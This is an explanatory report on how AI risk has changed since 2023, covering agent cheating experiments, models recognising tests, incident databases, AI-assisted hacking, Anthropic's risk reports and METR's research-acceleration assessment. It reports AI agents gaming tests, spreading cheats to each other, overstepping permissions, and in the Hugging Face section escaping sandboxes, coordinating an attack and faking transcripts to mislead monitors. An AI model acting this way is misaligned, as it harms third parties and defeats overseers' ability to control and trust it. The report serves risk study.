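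Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was planted to cheat every time. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

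The main limitations are that about four fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model and that every task was the same kind of programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so cheating does not always spread in this way.

The effect also doesn't seem to be new. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, from 9% to 86%, and Vaid found the same effect in a small open model from 2024. The experiments are therefore better evidence about exposure to this weakness than about whether models have become more inclined to cheat, for which they are poor evidence. The weakness hardly mattered when people used one chatbot at a time, but it matters more when hundreds of agents read each other's work.

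### Why comparisons over time are weak

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Overview* reports that in about 29% of the audit transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% on the sandbox test may therefore come from Mythos 5.2 recognising the test.

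There is some evidence that test recognition is not the main explanation for the improvement in 2025. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the final model was both much less suspicious and much better behaved. Leike's best guess is that recognition plays a fairly minor role, but he was writing only about Anthropic's models, before the latest ones came out.

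On CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they voiced suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. These rates don't show whether suspicion itself affects cheating, because the two groups of runs differ in opportunity. An agent that never finds the shortcut can't be suspicious of it and usually can't cheat either, so the runs without suspicion include many in which the agent had little chance to cheat.

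Small changes to a test can also affect the results more than a change of model. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose instructions asked the model to beat the best chess programs, which is impossible by honest play. GPT-6 Astra used a chess program for help in 90% of its games. When they changed one sentence to call the opponents "other players", it did so in 15%. Across all of CheatBench, adding the words "Don't cheat!" cut Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Changing the software around the model also raised the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, from 41.6% in Meta's own software to 96.6% in general-purpose software.

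Models may have become better at following instructions not to cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI risk, gives an example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) where adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate unchanged at 80%. But that example used a different task, which could explain the contrast with Astra.

Companies also train their models to pass these tests. Anthropic made training data to stop the blackmail, so near-zero blackmail rates since then are good evidence that it fixed the known problem, but weaker evidence of how models behave in situations nobody has thought of. New tests can find new problems, but they have no earlier results for comparison.

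The comparison with 2023 is the weakest of all, because GPT-4 could hardly act on its own. The 2023 agent that researched the wrong person for a phishing email failed through lack of ability, not good behaviour. An agent like that would probably score well on CheatBench because it would never find the shortcuts, and badly designed comparisons would then show behaviour getting worse when only ability had changed. A fairer measure is how often a model takes a shortcut once it has found one. Phan and colleagues compared models this way, but only as far back as 2025.

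### Lower rates and more harm

Leike thinks the progress of 2025 makes alignment look increasingly solvable. The use of reinforcement learning grew, the feared problems appeared, and fairly simple training reduced them. He doesn't claim to know how to align a superintelligence, but he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That model can then work on aligning a superintelligence, and people could still check its work because alignment research is their own field.

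This is a reasonable argument, and the outside tests of Opus 5.5 support the part about current models. Its weak point, which Leike acknowledges, is that researchers are still working "on easy mode", where they can read what a model did and understand why it was wrong. They will lose that ability on many tasks as models overtake people, and in 2025 his team made little progress on supervising work that has no clear right answer. A commenter on his post added that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human researchers make different ones and correct each other. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, also describes most current models as pretty well aligned, but its title is gloomier about what remains.

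Even if models keep behaving better, the number of harmful events can rise if use grows faster than the rate of harm falls. Suppose a better model cuts the rate of serious harm tenfold, from one run in 10,000 to one in 100,000, while use grows a hundredfold, from a million runs a day to 100 million. Harmful events then rise from 100 a day to 1,000.

These numbers are invented, but very low rates can matter in practice. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had overstepped its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, which could still be almost 1,000 in every ten million. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

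Longer tasks have a similar effect. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 1,000-step task. Its tendencies are the same in both, but the longer task gives it a hundred times as many opportunities. A test made up of short tasks would not show this increase in risk.

A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves. AISI has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, The Decoder reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, which GPT-4 could not have done even if it had tried. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, as quoted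 in *Section 4a*, another page of the summary. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that models in general have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

So Leike can be right that models behave better while the total danger from misbehaviour rises. The danger is almost certainly higher than in 2023, when agents got stuck on all but the easiest tasks and so could do very little harm. It is less clear whether it has also risen since the middle of 2025. On the sandbox test, the rate fell about thirteenfold in five months. If real behaviour improved that much, the use of agents would have to grow more than thirteenfold for the total danger to rise, unless each failure also became more harmful.

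Total risk also depends on the worst-behaved models in wide use, and differences in behaviour between companies' models are currently larger than most of the improvements from one model to the next. The progress is also easy to undo. Leike notes that because a model's behaviour is so easy to change, it would be "pretty easy" to produce an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

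## Records of use and of incidents

Tests measure how models behave when researchers give them a reason to misbehave. Outside the laboratory, the danger also depends on how widely models are used, and use has grown a great deal since 2023. Reported incidents have multiplied too, but their number is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A few well-documented cases are more informative, especially a break-in by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026.

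### How widely people use AI

OpenAI announced in November 2023 that about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, and over a billion people use them now. Although the later figures cover many products rather than one, ChatGPT was so dominant in 2023 that the number of users has probably grown roughly tenfold. Nearly all such figures originate with the companies, because only they can see how many people use their products.

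Business use has grown more slowly. According to Shadow AI Watch, a site that summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index, 88% of organisations now use AI. An earlier edition of the index gave 55% for 2023. This measure can't go much higher, and it doesn't distinguish firms whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot for help from firms that let agents run their accounts.

What people let AI do has changed more, and this probably matters more for risk. In 2023 a chatbot's mistake usually did no damage until somebody read the answer and acted on it, whereas an agent acts on its own output. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents in 2023. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of hacking tests in July 2026. Nobody seems to have counted the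 agents working with little supervision across the economy.

AI companies now also use AI for much of their own programming. Anthropic reports that AI writes roughly 90% of its code, but this figure doesn't measure how carefully people check that code. There seems to be no comparable figure for 2023, but GPT-4 couldn't program well enough to have written most of a company's software. The change matters for safety because these companies' code includes the programs that train the next models and the ones that are supposed to contain them.

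Military use is the hardest to measure. OpenAI had a blanket ban on it until January 2024. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts show that armed forces now have access to frontier models, but how much they use them, and for which decisions, is mostly secret.

### What the incident counts measure

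The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, according to Globaia, a site with its own timeline of AI failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The security blog RockCyber cites a rise of 56.4% between 2023 and 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The count grew about 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025.

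The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor with much larger totals. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a monthly count of 435 incidents at the start of 2026 and an average above 300 over the preceding months. Even 300 a month would be 3,600 a year, about ten times the other database's total for 2025. Both are meant to count AI incidents, so the gap shows how much the totals depend on what the compilers include.

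Both counts depend on the press. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor's software searches over 150,000 news articles a day for incidents. If editors assign more reporters to AI, the count can rise even if harm does not. It can also miss harm that nobody writes about. Our World in Data warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents, especially in regions with less media coverage, and that the database's editors keep revising the totals for past years. The AI Incident Database acknowledges in a 2026 roundup that it takes in many deepfake scams because the press reports many of them. The counts could also miss a type of fraud that was news in 2023 but had become too ordinary to report by 2026.

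Both collections also mix very different things. The AI Incident Database includes near harms as well as harms, and the OECD adds "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. Nine entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are dated 2 December 2026, and five of them are warnings about what AI might do. One is Elon Musk's remark in interviews that AI could cause human extinction, which the monitor's software filed under "Physical (death)". The entries for the day before, which count equally, include faked photographs of two South Korean actors on a date and a breach of Canadian government networks that exposed 125,000 documents.

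The mix of incidents is more informative than the total. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* finds that the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share caused deliberately has risen. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Incidents used to typically involve AI systems that failed at their tasks, but more of them now involve criminals using systems that work. This shift is consistent with the growth in capability, although press interest also affects these shares.

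Even a perfect count of incidents would need to be divided by a measure of use. The table shows the AI Incident Database's figures divided by the numbers of weekly users given above, using the February 2026 number of users for 2025.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the database | about 149 | 362 |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 700 million |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 1.5 | 0.5 |

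Incidents more than doubled, but the rate per user fell by about two thirds. This calculation is crude, because many incidents don't involve chatbots and one user in 2025 may do far more with AI than one in 2023. Other denominators, such as the number of tasks or the hours agents work, would give different trends, and there is no agreement on which to use. The OECD compares incidents with the volume of AI news, and by that measure they have fallen.

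The incident rate helps someone judge whether using AI has become safer, while the total number of incidents reflects the burden on society as a whole. But most of these incidents have little to do with mass deaths or loss of control, so individual cases are better evidence about those dangers than either number.

### Spies and thieves

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated and banned accounts over ten days, then published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a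 small number of cases and stole private data.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign. This share of the labour doesn't reflect the importance of what people did, such as choosing the targets. Claude also made up some login details and presented public information as secret. Outsiders cannot check the estimate against Anthropic's records, and the company used the announcement to argue that defenders need Claude too. Still, a capable attacker handed most of an operation to Claude, which goes far beyond the slight help to unsophisticated attackers that participants at Bletchley described in 2023.

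This way of working soon spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports the same methods among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. AI agents did nearly all of the work in another theft, which reached the data of about 200 organisations through a single supplier.

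Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are, but they are evidence that serious theft didn't require the best models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do for an attacker. This may explain why they were almost absent from the cases, but the company can only report the misuse it detects, and the models had been widely available for only a few months.

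### The break-in at Hugging Face

In each of those cases, people wanted to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It was mainly testing an internal research model that it never intended to release, along with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board in a software store that the agents shared. Another agent wrote "We've found other agents!" in its private reasoning.

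Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent came to coordinate much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing by deliberately ending their own runs to collect information for the rest. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

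The agents had little need to attack anyone, because they had found a universal cheat for the test within four hours, according to a summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). They hesitated to use it because they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. The investigators found that the agents' most common motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as early news reports had said. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

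According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal Labs, said the agents had accessed its systems too. The known harm was modest for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, though on 16 July the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside investigators.

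Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, with help from AI that sorts security alerts. It published its disclosure without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to the attack the next day.

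There had been signs since May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes in the same software store. By the end of that month some had reached the internet without permission, which an internal team at OpenAI noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked the store out of service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the store down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

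The investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had so much text to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, their main findings rest on about 1,300 full transcripts and on messages written by the agents involved in the incident. This is much better evidence than exists for any other incident of this kind.

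Other companies have had milder cases, and none has reported anything on the scale of the July incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. So the tendency to break rules for a better score is not limited to one OpenAI prototype.

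### The surge in attacks in autumn 2026

Since September 2026, harm from AI-assisted hacking has become much more visible. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about what the industry calls "Black October", and The Business Times published the results in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Most firms reported many more breaches than usual, and many put the increase between 30% and 100%. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. When one company tried to pay a ransom, the criminals asked it to wait because they were too busy.

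The firms don't all agree. Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents than a year earlier, but the number of severe incidents was flat. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. The firms also compared October with different periods, and most sell protection against the threat they described.

An explanation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would reconcile these reports. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. One would then expect many more routine break-ins but few additional severe ones, which is what Rapid7 reports.

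Hackers with AI tools took at least 125,000 files of military and commercial information from Canada's export control system, affecting about 4,600 people and organisations, according to Cybernews' *Hackers use AI to steal 125K sensitive files from Canadian government*. In late November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's benefits department, though payments continued and there was no evidence that customers' data had been lost. The prime minister said that AI appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government has not identified the tools. AI's role is also unclear in the largest loss of the autumn, the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* mentions the theft in its account of the surge in incidents, but that mention doesn't show that AI carried it out.

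This is the clearest evidence that greater capability and wider access have led to more actual harm, though none of it is catastrophic in the sense of mass deaths. GPT-4 could not have run such attacks in 2023.

### Two readings of a near miss

The Hugging Face incident did limited damage, so its importance for catastrophic risk depends on how else it might have gone. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get. Globaia gives a reason it might be the last, which is that a later group of agents could hide what it did. The agents in July had already learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another, and at least 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained such fakes. The fakes were small and easy to spot, but more capable agents might make better ones.

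The more reassuring reading is that a test designed to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities did so. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and the model mainly responsible was an unusually persistent prototype. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Greenblatt also writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to get a passing score, and showed no sign of trying to damage Hugging Face or permanently escape OpenAI's control.

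The second reading is right about the agents' aims, and this limits what the incident proves, because an agent that cheats on a test is still a long way from one that wants to take power. But "safeguards removed" is only partly true. OpenAI removed the filters that stop a model from hacking on request, but it kept the sandbox, the network controls and the security monitoring, and was relying on all three. The agents got through the sandbox and the network controls. The monitoring produced alerts, but no one stopped the agents in response. It is also unclear how far anyone's defences ended the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July for reasons that the investigators couldn't determine.

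How many near misses to expect for each disaster depends on how reliable the last barrier is. If the last barrier fails one time in ten when agents reach it, there will be nine near misses for every disaster, and people will have plenty of warning, but if it fails half the time, there will be only one. People can't tell from a single near miss which failure rate applies. The lower rate is more likely when barriers fail independently of each other. At OpenAI they did not fail independently, because an agent that found a way past one barrier posted it on the message board, where hundreds of others could use it to reach the next.

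Near misses can also make the world safer by prompting fixes. OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation for its agents and closer monitoring of their reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on whether the fixes work on more capable agents. After OpenAI found agents in control of the software store, it made repairs in early July that held for about a day.

Models were already exploiting flaws in their tests in early 2025, so a good forecaster would not have been surprised that OpenAI's agents tried to cheat. But the agents' ability to break into a well-defended company, and to organise hundreds of other agents to do it, is new since 2023.

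### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

No AI catastrophe happened between 2023 and 2026. This is evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but it barely helps in choosing between low ones. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time if the annual chance were 1%, and 99.7% of the time if it were 0.1%. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 49.3% instead of 50%.

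The absence of a catastrophe can't show whether the risk has risen either. If the annual risk had grown tenfold, from 0.1% in 2023 to 1% in 2026, the chance of no catastrophe in 2026 would still have been 99%. The annual risk would have to be above 63% for three years without a catastrophe to be less than 5% likely.

The number of events in the incident databases can't be used to estimate how often AI disasters will happen, though this method works for some other hazards. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen by counting small ones, because both come from the same process and their frequencies follow a regular pattern. Another hundred faked photographs of actors would raise the count of AI incidents by a hundred without making an engineered pandemic or a loss of control any more likely. Small and large hacks are more closely related, so the surge of October 2026 is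 better evidence about the risk of a very damaging cyberattack than about the risk of a pandemic or loss of control.

Counting uses of AI instead of years can give a low limit on the rate of catastrophe per use, but still allow for many catastrophes a year. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has worked *n* times in a row without a failure, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that record is about 3 divided by *n*. So 100 million agent runs without a catastrophe would suggest a rate of at most 3 in 100 million. If people run agents a billion times the following year, that limit allows for up to 30 catastrophes. The rule also assumes that the next billion runs are like the last 100 million, but each year's agents can do things that earlier ones couldn't. In June 2026, a long record without any attack like the one on Hugging Face would have been little reassurance. The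 notes that agents had been leaving for each other since May were a better guide to what came next.

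## Risk assessments by inspectors, companies and expert panels

Some inspectors, companies and expert panels publish assessments of the overall risk from AI, not just one of the factors behind it. They weigh what AI can do against the defences, so comparing successive editions comes closest to measuring change directly. Since early 2025, the assessed risk has either stayed the same or risen slightly. None of these series goes back to 2023, when participants at Bletchley judged that existing models posed no existential risk.

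### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, the review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), over 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues write that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the text.

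The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. The February 2026 edition reached much the same conclusion about newer systems, but noted that they were improving in the relevant areas. Experts remained divided about the future. According to a summary of the 2026 edition by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter. The 2025 edition described a similar split.

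The evidence behind the verdict changed more than the verdict did. The 2025 edition highlighted that one company had raised its own rating of the risk from biological weapons from "low" to "medium". A year later, several companies had added protections because they couldn't rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices make such weapons. As the law blog Inside Privacy points out in its summary, how much this raised the real risk was still very uncertain, because making such weapons involves practical obstacles that a model can't remove.

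Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some exploit loopholes in tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before a model's release. The verdict on loss of control relies partly on such tests, so it deserved less confidence in 2026 than in 2025, even though the wording was similar.

A yes-or-no verdict is also a poor measure of gradual change. AI systems could come most of the way towards being able to escape human control, and the correct answer to "could they do it now?" would still be no. The 2026 verdict is also already old, since the experts gave it two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents had at least some of the abilities needed to escape human control, because they could organise an attack lasting several days without OpenAI's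 knowledge. But they showed no sign of trying to escape OpenAI's control for good, so the attack doesn't refute the verdict.

### The wording of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has assessed the risk from its own models several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models the company had in use in the summer of 2025 acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Those models were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

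NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", almost the same rating it had given Opus 4. The model had occasionally sent emails without permission and had aggressively collected login tokens, which Anthropic attributed to the model trying to finish tasks by any means available. Since Opus 4.6 was much more capable than Opus 4, either better behaviour and better defences had offset the added capability, or the wording of the ratings is too coarse to show a change in risk.

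Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also published in February, covered more kinds of danger, including risks from AI that automates research. A second edition followed in August.

| Published | Models | Risk from misalignment | Risk from automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | not rated |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | "very low" | "very low" |
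| August 2026 | Models as of mid-July 2026 | "low" | "low" |

So Anthropic came to rate its later models as riskier than its earlier ones. This fits its remark in April that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Sources disagree about the table's February rating for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's comparison of the two editions, lists it as "low" in both. METR gives the February rating as "very low", and is more likely to be right because it reviewed that part of the edition in detail.

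The categories may not match exactly either. Anthropic's "sabotage" category in February had become "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August, and a change in definition could explain part of a change in rating.

In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, for a different reason. It had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Its defences had been weaker during those months than it believed, so its earlier rating was too favourable when published. The August revision corrects that mistake and provides little evidence about whether the danger was rising at the time.

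The disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic is honest, since a company that only wanted to look safe could have kept quiet about the gap. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the new information alarming but was moderately reassured overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

### Early evidence of recursive self-improvement

The rating for automated research is the most contested. In its extreme form, *recursive self-improvement* would involve an AI designing and training its successor without human help, but it can start much earlier, when AI only speeds up human researchers.

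METR's objections to the February edition centred on this earlier stage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low", though METR did not claim that the risk was high. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and in May 2026 METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

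It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

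Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined what the eightfold figure implied. Every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. His argument depends mostly on that condition, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

People's own estimates are no more reliable. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They thought the figure had been 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 times a year later. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

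One reason for doubt is METR's own trial from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed AI was making them about 20% faster. By February 2026, METR thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI than in that trial. It couldn't say how much more, because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

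Even a correct figure for individual productivity would not measure how much AI progress had sped up. Anthropic's staff had credited Mythos with a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that AI helped as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered that very unlikely. Even if it were true, progress might not be four times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run and have limited computing power.

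### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether the models are improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR had a closer view of how fast an AI company's research is moving than any other outsider is known to have had. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of how much computing power Anthropic used for training, measures of how efficiently it used that power, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive,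 and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration.

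Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. With other reasonable methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower number. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent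 acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 may be more accurate.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

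The choice of baseline also matters. According to Infobae, METR is concerned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look better than it was. For the industry as a whole, though, that period was fast, because progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up in early 2024. Reasoning models seem to have driven this, since Epoch AI found that scores rise two to three times as fast among them as among other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic is in addition to that earlier acceleration.

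### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring better researchers or having a good idea. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the causes add up, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

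The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment, because METR could not observe Anthropic without AI. It had to infer AI's share from interviews, surveys and internal records, much of which it could not publish. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

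METR's interviewees said that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, not by doing research alone, though METR saw signs that AI's independent work would soon matter more. So the evidence supports an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which people still make the most important decisions, but it doesn't show that AI can take over those decisions. In June, Anthropic called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce a model able to do so, The Decoder reports. But the company also pointed out that most progress consists of small improvements, which Claude already handles well.

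### Whether the process feeds on itself

Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating when AI models speed up AI research. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the same amount of work by 20%. If every generation needed the same amount of work, the intervals would shrink to 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. But good ideas may get harder to find. If each generation needs 25% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and the interval stays at 12 months. If each needs 50% more, the next interval grows to 14.4 months and progress slows.

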